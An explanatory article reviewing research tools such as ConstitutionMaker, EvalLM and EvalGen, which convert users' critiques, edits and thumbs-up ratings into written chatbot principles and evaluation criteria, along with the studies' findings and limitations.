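# Interactive tools that turn user critiques into chatbot principles

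## Why people need help turning reactions into rules

Interactive principle-writing tools are research systems that turn a person's ordinary-language reactions to a chatbot's answers into written rules for the chatbot to follow. Some produce a standard for grading answers instead. ConstitutionMaker, an early example from Google Research in 2023, was a response to an annoyance that most chatbot users will recognise.

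A user asks a music-recommendation chatbot about a genre, and it explains the genre straight away. The user says they would have preferred a question or two about their own tastes first. The chatbot adjusts for the rest of the conversation, but the user has to make the same correction in a new conversation because nothing saved it. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) used this case to describe ChatGPT and Google's Bard as they worked at the time. The paper calls steering a model by reacting to its outputs "interactive critique". It points out that users also have to know that a correction can change the chatbot's behaviour, and have to word it in a way that does.

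Chatbots have gained memory since then. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in October 2026, lists past chats, saved memories and custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes) among the sources ChatGPT can draw on, and warns that memory does not retain every detail. This helps with facts about a person but seems to help much less with how the person wants to be helped.

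Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested this with four simulated users whose personalities were based on television characters. Over 99 sessions, covering four months of each user's life, the user reacted to an assistant's behaviour without ever naming the setting they wanted, much as a real person might complain about a reminder without stating a rule for reminders. The researchers then checked whether the assistant picked the behaviour the user preferred. With no memory, it did so 49.6% of the time, barely above the 45.2% expected from random choice. Three memory systems that search past exchanges for relevant passages scored about 50%. A system that keeps a notes file and reads it in full every time reached 59.2%, but it also carried preferences into the wrong context, such as when a request to take one task at a time, made in a personal chat, resurfaced at work.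 In two cases that the team traced through the search-based systems, the user's objection was stored, but the search failed to retrieve it.

In the same experiment, when Li and colleagues stated the correct preference in the prompt, every model they tried selected the right behaviour at least 96% of the time for every user. So the models can mostly use a rule once it is written in the prompt, and the weak point is turning a complaint into a rule. However, the researchers did not test ChatGPT's own memory, and the models found selecting a behaviour easier than carrying it out. For five of the settings, including terse answers, only 60% of the correct selections led to a reply that fitted. Saved rules can also fail outright. ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes for people whose custom instructions forbade them. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's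 chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced a fix.

### Principles, constitutions and criteria

A system prompt is text placed before a conversation to instruct the model without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Users normally do not see it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content. If a user then asks for a picture of Nintendo's Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse, because the system prompt outranks the user's message. The AI company Anthropic puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in the apps for its chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, this prompt supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually.

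A principle is a plain-language rule for how a chatbot should behave, such as "Ask about the user's interests before giving an itinerary". A chatbot's or model's full list of principles is called its constitution.

People can apply a principle through the prompt or through training. The prompt is simpler, since someone adds a line of text and the model's next answer takes it into account. ConstitutionMaker works this way. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) applied principles through training in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using principles from a short list, then trained a model on the rewrites. In a second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and those choices supplied the reward signal for further training.

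Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, but in January 2026 it replaced a list of standalone principles with a new version that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. The company argues that a model that understands these reasons will cope better with unforeseen situations, and it now reserves strict rules for a few high-stakes matters. This is a real objection to writing chatbot behaviour as a list of rules. It is weaker for someone building a travel bot than for a company training a general-purpose model, because the travel bot will face fewer situations and its maker can quickly rewrite a bad rule.

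A criterion differs from a principle, even when the two are worded identically. It is a named and described standard for judging a chatbot's outputs after it has answered. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an invented user of *EvalLM*, a tool for testing prompts. The user, Emily, wants a model to explain science to young children through examples. She defines a criterion called "Language Simplicity", and a second language model scores the outputs of two versions of her prompt against it. On one sample, her improved prompt loses because its output uses more complex terms. The criterion helps her find the fault, but to change what the model writes, she has to add a requirement to the prompt that it simplify complex words first.

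In Constitutional AI, a principle guides the model when it rewrites an answer, and in the later stage a principle is the standard for choosing between two answers. The same sentence can serve both purposes, but one that works well as a standard may be a poor instruction. For example, a judge can assess whether "the answer suits a child," but that sentence gives the model little idea of what to do differently.

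### What eight professionals found hard

Before settling the design of ConstitutionMaker, Petridis and colleagues ran a small formative study to find out what the tool should do. They held a one-hour workshop with six software engineers and two designers from one large technology company, all of whom had written prompts before. Each participant picked a chatbot to build and spent 25 minutes writing principles for it in an early version of the tool, which offered no help with turning feedback into rules. The group then discussed what had been difficult. From the workshop and some follow-up sessions, the team collected 79 principles for chatbots as varied as a chemistry tutor, a show recommender and a game master for role-playing games.

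The participants described writing a principle as two steps, and a person could get stuck on either. People first have to say what is wrong with the chatbot's answer, then turn that criticism into a rule. The first step is hard because people usually dislike an answer before they have a reason.

Even participants with a clear reason for their reaction were unsure how to phrase it as a principle. One piece of feedback in the study, for example, was that the chatbot had not introduced itself. Petridis and colleagues pair this complaint with a rule that the chatbot should introduce itself at the start of the conversation and state what it can help with. The rule adds when the introduction should happen and what it should cover, and the writer has to come up with both. Participants found that concrete principles like this, which specify what to do and when, generally worked better than looser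 ones.

Participants also had trouble forming a reaction in the first place. Even in 2023, a model could hold a convincing conversation from a short description of the bot, and participants often found its answers passable. They could tell the answers were not perfect, but without a glaring error to point at, they had trouble imagining better ones. ConstitutionMaker addressed this by showing three candidate answers at a time so that users could compare them. The problem has probably grown as models have improved, since glaring errors are the easiest thing to write a rule about.

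Participants also wanted to know whether their principles had any effect. The early tool let them restart the conversation, but they could not switch a single principle off and on to see the difference.

Eight colleagues at one company are a small and unusually skilled sample. People who have never written a prompt are unlikely to find the work easier, and newer interviews suggest that they don't. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about correcting chatbots. Eleven were experienced users, and the other five were less so and included school teachers and retired people. The same two difficulties appeared. One participant found it hard to explain why a response was wrong, and another knew what they wanted but lacked "the right adjectives". People often typed comments as vague as "Improve the flow". Their feedback concerned the latest answer and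 was soon forgotten. Several of the less experienced users had not realised that they could give feedback, a lack of awareness that Petridis and colleagues had noted three years earlier.

Sharma and colleagues also cite WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from about a million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4% of which contained any feedback. Users who gave none may have been unable to put a complaint into words, unwilling to bother, or happy with the answer. The interviews support the first two explanations but don't show how much of the silence each accounts for. These users were also trying to finish a task rather than write standing rules, and many found it quicker to start again or fix the result by hand.

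### The kinds of principles people wrote

Petridis and colleagues sorted the 79 principles mainly by when each one applies. Unconditional principles apply at every turn of the conversation, while conditional ones apply only in certain situations, which may depend on the conversation so far, the user's latest message or what the chatbot is about to do.

| Kind of principle | What it sets or depends on | Example |
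|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Personality | "Act grumpy all the time" |
| Unconditional | Guardrails on content | "Don't talk about anything but planning a vacation" |
| Unconditional | Form of the answer | "Limit responses to 20 words" |
| Conditional | The whole conversation history | "Generate an itinerary after all the information has been collected" |
| Conditional | The user's latest message | If the user mentions last night's cuisine, recommend a different one |
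| Conditional | The chatbot's next action | "When providing a list of suggestions, use free text rather than bullet points" |

The conditional principles resemble small computer programs. Each contains a test, which the model has to apply as the conversation goes on, and an action to take once the test succeeds. Some tests are much harder than others. The cuisine rule requires the model to read one message, while the itinerary rule requires it to review everything the user has said and decide whether "all the information" is there, without defining what that information is. A person hiring a human travel agent could leave that unsaid, but a chatbot may not fill the gap as the writer intended.

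Conditional principles also differ in how many turns they take to fulfil. A chatbot can follow "Before recommending a restaurant, ask the user for their location" in a single turn. The writer of the role-playing game bot wanted it to put small obstacles in the way when the player tries to do something, and not let the player succeed at the first attempt. To comply, the model has to block the player at first, keep track of having done so, and let the player succeed later. A travel-bot principle about asking questions one by one to learn the user's preferences also takes several turns.

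The travel-bot rule shows that the categories are imprecise. Petridis and colleagues list it among the conditional principles, although its wording states no condition. Presumably it applies when the chatbot does not yet know what the user likes, and the writer felt no need to say so. Petridis and colleagues also published no count for each type, so the classification shows the range of rules that people want but not which they want most.

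Later collections from different settings contain similar instructions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of the standing rules that programmers write for the AI coding tool Cursor, found personas, output formats and conditional sequences, such as an instruction to add a changelog entry whenever a request begins with a certain word. About half of the code repositories had rules like these about how the model should behave, but rules about the project and its coding conventions were far more common. Neumann and colleagues sorted 1,309 real system prompts into seven topics. Role, communication style, and safety and compliance correspond roughly to the personality, form and guardrails of the 2023 workshop. The prompts also contain a good deal that nobody would think to write just because they disliked an answer, such as which tools the model can use and what time it is.

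## How praise, critiques and rewrites become principles

The model behind ConstitutionMaker generates each reply from what Petridis and colleagues call the dialogue prompt. This prompt contains a description of the bot's purpose, the principles written so far, and the conversation up to the user's latest message. A new principle can therefore affect the next reply.

The tool shows the model's three top-ranked replies to that prompt. Under each reply, the user can praise it (the tool calls this "kudos"), critique it or rewrite it, and each of these options produces a principle.

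Praise and critique both use two further prompts. Each is a few-shot prompt, which includes a few worked examples of the task before the real case. The first produces three rationales for why the reply the user chose is good, if the user clicked kudos, or bad, if the user clicked critique. The user picks one or types their own. The second prompt turns that rationale into a principle, using the conversation so far to determine when the principle should apply. In the example that Petridis and colleagues give, a user complains that a music bot did not ask about preferences. The resulting principle tells the bot to find out which genres or artists the user currently listens to before recommending music.

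The two prompts correspond to the two steps where people in the 2023 workshop got stuck: finding a reason and phrasing it as a rule.

In a rewrite, the user edits the reply into what it should have been, without having to explain why, and the model receives both versions. It first writes a "thought" about how they differ, then a principle based on that thought. Petridis and colleagues added the intermediate step because their earlier prompts, which went straight to a principle, captured the difference less well. Capturing it would be hard because a rewritten reply might be shorter and friendlier than the original and also end with a question. The model has to infer which of those changes the user cared about, whereas users usually name the problem in a critique.

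The tool then adds the new principle to the list in the dialogue prompt, where the user can read and edit it. After a critique, the tool immediately generates new replies so the user can see whether the principle helped. The user can also rewind the conversation to try a principle at an earlier point. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model answers again with the current principles in its prompt. Restarting deletes the whole conversation.

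Rewinding partly meets the workshop participants' wish to see what a principle does. But a model can give different replies to the same prompt, so a better reply after rewinding may be due to chance. Seeing three replies at once makes this easier to judge.

If the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the tool drops the oldest turns until the rest fits. The principles stay in the prompt, but the tool may drop facts they depend on. For example, a rule about waiting until the user has given all the necessary information can fail if the user mentioned their budget in a dropped turn. Models now accept much longer prompts than they did in 2023, so this would happen far later in a conversation today.

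### From a complaint to a rule

One participant in the tool's user study was writing principles for VacationBot, a holiday-planning assistant. She told it she was planning a week in Japan, and it immediately replied with a full itinerary.

The reply had no obvious error. The dialogue prompt told the model that it was a holiday planner, and the user had supplied a destination and a length of stay. But the participant didn't like the reply and chose to critique it. None of the suggested rationales captured her objection, so she typed her own: "This response is bad because it does not take into account the user's interests."

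The second prompt combined that sentence with the conversation about Japan and produced the rule that, when the user mentions a location, the bot should "ask them questions about what they are interested in" before giving an itinerary. The tool added the rule to the dialogue prompt and generated new replies, which Petridis and colleagues do not reproduce. The participant said that the rule matched what she had in mind, and that the tool put such things into words "a little bit better than I could".

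The model added much of the rule itself, though. She had pointed out a fault without saying how to fix it. Asking questions is one fix, but the bot could also have offered several itineraries for different tastes, or drafted one and invited changes. She also hadn't said when the bot should ask. The model made the mention of a location the trigger and extended the rule from Japan to every destination.

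Those guesses are sensible, but they could be wrong. Taken literally, the rule applies even when someone mentions where they went last year, and it makes no exception for a user who has already described their interests. A good model would probably handle both cases. Only the participant checked whether the guesses were right, and she had just one sentence and one conversation to judge from.

Sometimes the user contributes even less, only selecting a reason the model has written. Another participant asked FoodBot, a meal-planning assistant, which pizzeria on a list had the best thin crust, and it named one. He disliked the answer without knowing why, so he picked a suggested rationale that faulted it for leaving out the other pizzerias. The model turned this into a rule that if the user asks about an attribute of the items in a list, the chatbot should cover every item that has it. The participant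 said afterwards that the suggestion gave him one of many possible reasons for his dislike. Such suggestions help a user who is stuck, but the tool has no way to check whether the selected reason is why he disliked the reply or is only plausible.

The model also sets how general the rule is. The music rule is specific to genres and artists. In another session, a participant planning a trip with two young children praised a reply for saying that the suggested hikes suited them. The model turned this praise into the principle "Consider information previously inputted by the user when providing recommendations", which covers almost anything a user might say. The user can edit the wording afterwards, but has no separate control for how broad the rule is.

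### Other designs for the conversion step

Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Roleplay-doh*, adapted the same three kinds of feedback for experienced counsellors, who used them to build AI patients for novices to practise on. Their tool shows one reply at a time. They reasoned that counsellors can tell without comparing alternatives when a reply doesn't sound like a real patient, and that a single reply keeps the exchange closer to normal conversation. This makes sense for people who have spent years listening to patients, but someone designing a food bot has less experience to judge a reply against and may need the alternatives more.

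The team also published its conversion prompts. Each contains instructions, one worked example and then the real case, which includes the conversation, the patient's reply, and the counsellor's explanation or rewritten version. In the worked example, the patient feels that they are failing people, and a helper insists that the patient is capable and energetic. The patient thanks the helper and says they feel a lot better. The critique is that a patient should not agree so quickly. The resulting rule is that the patient should respond to encouragement with hesitation and doubt.

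The praise prompt produces the same rule from a good reply, in which the patient says "I don't know.... Am I really?" The rewrite prompt produces it from a bad reply and a better one, after first describing how they differ. Louie and colleagues found GPT-3.5 good enough for converting praise and critiques but used the stronger GPT-4 for rewrites, which suggests that rewrites were harder to interpret.

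They wanted rules that state what should happen and when, and that apply beyond the original conversation. But the published instructions contain no explicit request for a general rule. Only the worked example shows that the rule should be general, by replacing the helper's specific reassurance with "encouraging words", and one example gives little guidance on how far to generalise.

In the user study, 25 counsellors created 123 principles this way, and 14 (11.4%) needed manual editing. That rate is fairly low, but some of the other 109 may have been mediocre principles that counsellors left alone. One counsellor also found that the patient did not always follow a principle, gave the feedback again, and got another principle much like the first. The conversion prompts do not include existing principles, so the model cannot detect duplicates, which helps explain the repetition.

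*Model Alignment*, a Python library from Google's PAIR research team, builds on ConstitutionMaker and takes the same three kinds of feedback, but a new comment can also change existing principles. The library may delete a principle that the comment contradicts, or update a related one instead of adding another.

PAIR's example starts with a prompt that asks for three uses for an item. Given scissors, the model suggests cutting paper, cloth and hair. The developer objects that the list has no creative uses, and the library produces the principle "Include at least one creative use for the item". The next list keeps paper and cloth but replaces hair with paper snowflakes. The principle addresses the complaint as worded, but PAIR introduces the prompt as one for finding creative uses, and two of the three suggestions are still ordinary. The model added the words "at least one", which required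 fewer creative uses than the developer probably wanted.

The library can also skip principles and edit the prompt directly. In the scissors case, the prompt itself would then ask for three uses "including at least one creative use". This takes one model call per comment instead of two (one to write the principle and one to update the prompt), but the developer doesn't get a separate list of rules that people can inspect or reuse in another prompt. According to Google's *model alignment* documentation, the "refine prompt" feature in Vertex AI Studio, the company's commercial development tool, is based on the direct method. Developers who use it have to work out from the revised prompt which behaviour each comment changed.

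In a third design, *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), small groups of experts draft a policy (a set of rules for a model) together. The group edits a chatbot's reply in a shared document and saves it. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, then analyses the edits alongside the current policy and the group's standards for a good policy (its "heuristics"), such as clear wording. It suggests a policy statement to move future replies towards the edited version. The statement enters the policy only if someone accepts it.

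The experts in the study accepted every suggestion, but one of them explained that suggestions were useful even when they "weren't necessarily dead on", because they gave the group ideas for other statements. People may accept a suggested rule as a first draft, so acceptance rates are a poor measure of how well the rule reflects the user's edit.

| Tool and feedback | What the person supplies | What else the model uses | Result |
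|---|---|---|---|
| ConstitutionMaker, praise or critique | A reason, chosen from three or typed | The conversation so far | A principle, usually with a condition |
| ConstitutionMaker, rewrite | A rewritten reply | The original reply | A note on the difference, then a principle |
| Roleplay-doh, all three kinds | A typed reason or a rewritten reply | The conversation and the original reply | A principle meant to hold in other conversations |
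| PAIR's library, all three kinds | A reason or a rewritten reply | The existing principles | A principle added, updated or deleted |
| PolicyPad, edited reply | A reply that the group has edited | The current policy and heuristics | A suggested policy statement |

### Inferring rules from ordinary edits

People using these tools know they are giving feedback, but people also correct a model's work during ordinary use. For example, someone who asks an assistant to draft an email will often fix the draft before sending it, without telling the assistant why.

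In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) tried to learn from the corrections users make to an assistant's drafts. They measured the user's effort by edit distance, Δ, which is the fewest tokens (words or parts of words) one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. If the assistant writes draft y<sub>t</sub> in round t and the user changes it to y′<sub>t</sub>, the effort in that round is c<sub>t</sub> = Δ(y<sub>t</sub>, y′<sub>t</sub>). They aimed to minimize the total effort over all rounds.

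The CIPHER method has a model describe the preference that best explains each substantial edit. It stores that description with a numerical representation of the document the user was working on. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their stored preferences if there are several, and puts the result in the prompt. If the user barely changes a draft, the draft already satisfied their preference, so CIPHER stores the preference it has just used. If the model had to explain such a small edit, it would wrongly describe the user as having no preference.

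A ConstitutionMaker principle can include a condition for when it applies, such as "when the user mentions a location". CIPHER's descriptions don't need one, because the search for similar documents determines when each preference applies.

The experiments suggest that this matters a lot. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user who wanted different styles for different sources, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful stories for news articles. Over 200 summaries, the user's edits totaled about 48,300 tokens when the assistant learned nothing, and about 57,900 when it kept revising a single preference for every kind of document. The best version of CIPHER reduced the total to about 33,000. For emails, the single preference reduced the total from about 31,100 tokens to 26,900, while the best version of CIPHER reduced it to 8,400.

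The preferences CIPHER inferred were only partly right. For summaries of academic papers, the simulated user wanted tweets in simple English, with emojis, an inquisitive tone and some foreshadowing. After more than 190 rounds, one of CIPHER's descriptions was "Concise, conversational, and whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis". This included the emojis but not the foreshadowing, and the bullet points probably came from the Wikipedia summaries. When an assistant was given the true preferences, the user's edits to its summaries totaled only about 6,600 tokens, so CIPHER still had much room to improve.

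Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, objected to learning from edits because the assistant's draft influences what the user writes. Their method, PROSE, compares the assistant's attempt with something the user wrote independently. The model describes the user's preferences, uses that description to write a new attempt, compares it with the user's text and revises the description. It repeats these steps for up to five rounds. PROSE then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and checks each one against the user's earlier writing. It discards parts with too little support, such as a preference for personal details about characters that fitted only one passage.

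On a scale where 0 is a model with no information about the user and 100 is a model that has the user's true preferences, PROSE scored about 73. A version of CIPHER adapted to learn from the same writing samples scored about 40. Most of that 33-point gain came from better prompts rather than the new procedure, since a version that worked like CIPHER but used PROSE's improved prompts scored about 61. The check against earlier writing added less than two points.

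Pasting the user's past writing into the prompt, with no description of preferences, did better still, at about 84. With GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, the two methods were roughly equal, and on average a combination of both scored highest. Turning examples into a written rule evidently loses some information, but the user can read and correct the rule. PROSE's descriptions also took up about a tenth as much space in the prompt as the examples.

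Nearly all of these results depend on a language model simulating the user. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of this kind of experiment with GPT-4o and 30 real people. They tested one method based on past examples and another based on a running list of inferred preferences. With simulated users, both methods beat, after a single round, an assistant that learned nothing. With people, only the list brought a significant improvement, and Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because the eight people in that group seemed mostly to be deleting sentences. They concluded that neither method was worth the extra computation.

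The study was small, and the team excluded more than half of those who finished it, mostly for rushing or for leaving the first summary unchanged. The study's methods also lacked CIPHER's search for similar documents. These limitations mean it doesn't show that CIPHER fails with real users, but it makes the simulated results much less convincing. GPT-4o edited more heavily and more consistently than people did, which made its preferences easier to infer.

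One example shows how an inference can go wrong. A participant had to adapt a summary of NotebookLM, Google's note-taking tool, for young children watching television, using simple words and making it exciting and fun to listen to. The participant mostly cut text, leaving two rather dry sentences. From that single edit, GPT-4o inferred 11 preferences, including a "straightforward and factual tone" and a lack of imagery or figurative language.

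This is nearly the opposite of what the instructions for a children's programme required. The original summary had no imagery either, so the participant hadn't removed any. But the model was prompted to infer preferences from the changes the user had made "(or not made)", and it treated features the participant had left alone as things they wanted. More likely, the participant was working quickly and did the minimum.

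Some later systems require less guessing from the model. *DoubleAgents* (2025), for example, uses AI agents to draft outreach plans and emails for a user. Its prompts tell the model to briefly describe what the user changed and at what stage of the work, with the instruction "Do not infer motives." A typical record would note that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first writing to Jack about available dates. For emails, the system learns only from changes to format and style, so a corrected date doesn't become a preference. Such a record is less likely to be wrong than an inferred rule, but it doesn't show whether the user prefers "Thanks," in every email or only with Jack.

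Another option is to ask people for their reasons. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people choose between responses and explain their choices in writing, and a model rephrases each explanation as a candidate principle. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, inferred principles from choices alone. Written reasons give the model much more information, but people again have to put their reactions into words, a difficulty that ConstitutionMaker's suggested rationales were meant to ease.

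## How judgements of outputs become evaluation criteria

ConstitutionMaker's users judged a new principle by reading the next three replies. That can show whether the principle helped in one conversation, but a developer also needs to know how it affects hundreds of others. Kim and colleagues interviewed eight prompt designers from universities and companies, all of whom checked outputs by hand. Because this was slow, the designers tried each new version of a prompt on only one to three inputs. Some checked only the qualities they cared about most, and one found that fixing a prompt for one quality made it fail on another.

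A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs against criteria. It can evaluate far more outputs than a person can, but someone has to specify the criteria, and people struggle with that for much the same reasons that they struggle to write principles.

### Comparing two prompts in EvalLM

EvalLM, the tool that Kim and colleagues built after those interviews, takes a task instruction, two prompts to compare and a set of inputs. The user can pick inputs by hand or let the tool draw a varied sample by grouping similar inputs and taking some from different groups. A model then answers each input under both prompts, and the two outputs appear side by side. Kim and colleagues chose comparison because earlier research had found that people and models can compare two outputs more easily than they can rate one alone.

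Users can write their own criteria or adapt them from a built-in dictionary drawn from published research.

The judge receives the task instruction, the input, the two outputs and the criteria. It doesn't see the two prompts, because their wording might bias its scores. For each criterion, it explains how the outputs compare, quotes the fragments it relied on, and gives each output a score out of 10. The output with the higher score wins on that criterion, and equal scores are a tie. Asking for the explanation before the scores can improve the scoring, and it also lets the user check the judge's reasoning.

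Model judges often favour whichever output comes first, so EvalLM alternates the order. They also tend to overrate their own writing, so GPT-4 did the judging while GPT-3.5 wrote the outputs. Users can run the same comparison several times and take the majority result.

A second component reviews the criteria. It can refine unclear criteria, merge overlapping ones, or split one that covers too much. In the user study, one participant had a criterion called "Engagingness", defined as whether the response was engaging in a way that let a young child understand the concept. The component suggested splitting it into "Simplicity", meaning language and ideas a young child can understand, and "Creativity", meaning elements such as analogies or stories that make the concept interesting. A single engagingness score would not distinguish a simple but dull answer from a vivid but confusing one. The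 participant accepted the split and said it helped them see how the two qualities differed and depended on each other.

The reviewer's instructions forbid adding or removing information, but the model added analogies and stories, which the participant had not mentioned. The model behind ConstitutionMaker similarly specified when VacationBot should ask its questions. Adding analogies and stories was harmless here, but the judge would check for analogies from then on.

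People can also find out what is wrong with a criterion by watching a judge apply it. In Kim and colleagues' invented example, Emily runs a larger test with two judges and sees that they often disagree about "Language Simplicity". When she reads the cases, she finds that GPT-4 also penalizes complicated sentences, whereas she only cares about vocabulary, so she changes the criterion to "Simple Vocabulary". She might not have noticed the ambiguity by rereading her original description, because she knew what she meant by it.

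### How closely the judge agreed with people

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on MT-Bench, a public set of 80 requests with pairs of model responses and human votes on which is better. They took the 19 requests that involved writing or role-play, where taste matters most, and had GPT-4 compare the responses in three ways.

In one condition, the evaluator judged overall quality. In another, it judged three general criteria that a model had picked from a list of 12 as most relevant to the request. In the last, it judged criteria that the reviewer had made by splitting and refining those three to suit the request, and the researchers accepted every change the reviewer suggested. When there were several criteria, the response that won on most of them won overall.

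| What GPT-4 judged | Kappa | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria refined for the request | 0.485 | 0.713 |
| Quality as a whole | 0.430 | 0.699 |
| Three general criteria | 0.420 | 0.639 |

Kappa measures how much agreement exceeds chance. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa between two randomly chosen human annotators was 0.496. By this measure, GPT-4 with specific criteria agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

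Specific criteria outperformed overall quality by only 1.4 percentage points, which is very little on 19 requests. They outperformed general criteria by 7.4 points, which suggests that general criteria can be worse than none. A judge told to score three broad qualities may miss what the request asked for. In one set of travel blogs, the judge considered only how many attractions each blog covered when assessing overall quality, but with specific criteria it also considered how well the blog described them.

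A more basic limitation of the test is that the human votes record only which response was better overall, so they can't show whether the judge applied "Simplicity" or "Creativity" as a person would. Weighting every criterion equally also caused errors, since some matter far more than others. Kim and colleagues point out that avoiding a wrong medical diagnosis should outweigh readability.

Two people with grading experience checked the explanations behind 194 of the judge's decisions on single criteria. Nearly all the explanations described the outputs accurately, and 91.4% were logical, but only 84.2% considered only the criterion. In the rest, the judge also considered other qualities, often how detailed the outputs were. So a prompt that produces longer answers might win on a criterion that has nothing to do with length. The judge could also be superficial. For example, it accepted that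 news headlines had addressed ethical dilemmas because they contained the phrase "ethical concerns".

### What twelve prompt designers did with EvalLM

In the user study, twelve people with prompting experience each spent 35 minutes with the full EvalLM and 35 minutes with a version that had no judge or reviewer, where they compared the outputs themselves. They wrote prompts for explaining science to a young child and for suggesting new angles on a news story.

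| Average per participant | With judge and reviewer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs evaluated | 20.42 | 10.08 |
| Prompts tested | 5.00 | 8.42 |
| Changes made to criteria | 22.67 | 13.33 |
| Clarity of their criteria (own rating, out of 7) | 6.42 | 4.92 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 3.92 | 5.58 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.50 | 5.25 |

Kim and colleagues report in their abstract that participants reached satisfactory prompts with 59% fewer revisions, but the paper's averages show a reduction of about 41%, from 8.42 prompts to 5.00. Since 5.00 is 59% of 8.42, they probably reported the share that remained as the share saved. The 41% reduction is still large, and the difference was statistically significant.

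Participants changed their prompts less and their criteria more when they had help. They ended up with about four criteria with or without help, but felt that the criteria were clearer with it. When they did the comparisons by hand, they took shortcuts, on average checking nearly half of their samples against only some of their criteria.

None of this shows that the prompts were better. Participants were slightly more satisfied with their prompts when they had help (5.67 against 5.17), but the difference was not significant. Kim and colleagues chose not to have outsiders rate the prompts because outsiders might value different qualities. That is a fair reason, but the choice leaves participants' own opinions as the only evidence of quality.

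Participants rated their trust in the judge at 4.91 out of 7 on average, and most checked its explanations, particularly when their prompt had lost or tied. But some thought the judge might be more reliable than they were, because they had been skimming the outputs and going by feeling. The one participant who preferred working by hand said she kept worrying about the judge's evaluations and mostly tried to satisfy them instead of using her own ideas.

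Her complaint applies to the criteria too. Most of them originally came from the dictionary, and participants revised almost 79% of their final criteria using the reviewer's suggestions. They may well have agreed with every change, but a person who accepts a well-worded criterion from a model can feel that it is clear without having decided that it is what they want.

### Choosing checks with a thumbs up or down

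EvalLM lets users record their own verdicts and see how often the judge matches them, but the user study didn't cover this feature. EvalGen, the tool presented in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), is built around this comparison.

In EvalGen, GPT-4 first reads the user's prompt and suggests criteria that an output either passes or fails. The user edits the list and decides whether to test each criterion with code, which suits a word limit, or with a model judge, which suits something like tone. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, such as different Python functions or differently worded instructions to a judge.

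While GPT-4 generates candidate checks, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen runs the checks on the same outputs and, for each criterion, keeps the one that best matches the user's grades, so the user doesn't have to explain why one wording of a check is better than another.

To measure the match, Shankar and colleagues use two quantities. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. The user's grades decide which outputs count as good or bad. A useful set of checks has high coverage and a low false failure rate, and EvalGen combines the two into a single score:

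alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that pass, so it is low if either number is low. For example, checks that fail every output have perfect coverage but an alignment of zero.

Shankar and colleagues tried this on 100 product descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written from Amazon product details and customer reviews. Two of the researchers graded all of them, 51 as good and 49 as bad. They gave EvalGen four criteria (no negative reviews, no links, correct formatting and a word limit) and 16 of the 100 grades. The four resulting checks had a coverage of 0.73 and a false failure rate of 0.39. Alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, was 66.5%.

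The checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones, so more than a third of the descriptions they flagged were fine. That might be acceptable for choosing descriptions for a person to review, but a shop that used the checks to block descriptions automatically would lose a lot of good ones.

SPADE, an earlier system used for comparison, generates criteria without user input. It had access to all 100 grades and produced nine checks, including one that searched the descriptions for phrases such as "never order". At the same false failure rate, its coverage was 0.49, for an alignment of 54.4%. On a second task, extracting information from medical conversations, the two systems tied. Both caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks instead of five. Choosing the criteria by hand therefore helped substantially on the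 first task but only shortened the list on the second. The researchers made these choices themselves, and they knew the data well.

EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs up passes every criterion, but a thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. A poor check for links could therefore get credit for failing a description that the user disliked for being too long. Four of the nine people in the user study asked to grade each criterion separately, which would fix this but take more of their time.

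### Criteria drift

That study involved nine practitioners who had built products or company systems with language models. They had up to 40 minutes to check the output of a prompt that picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them. Most liked EvalGen as a starting point, and eight were pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted.

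Participants were much less sure that the checks matched their grades, rating the match between 1 and 6 on a 7-point scale, with an average of 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attributed this mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria while grading. Participants needed criteria to judge outputs, but they had to look at outputs to work out their criteria. The researchers called the resulting change in people's criteria "criteria drift".

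Participants' criteria changed in two ways, and five of the nine participants showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained an exception, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns.

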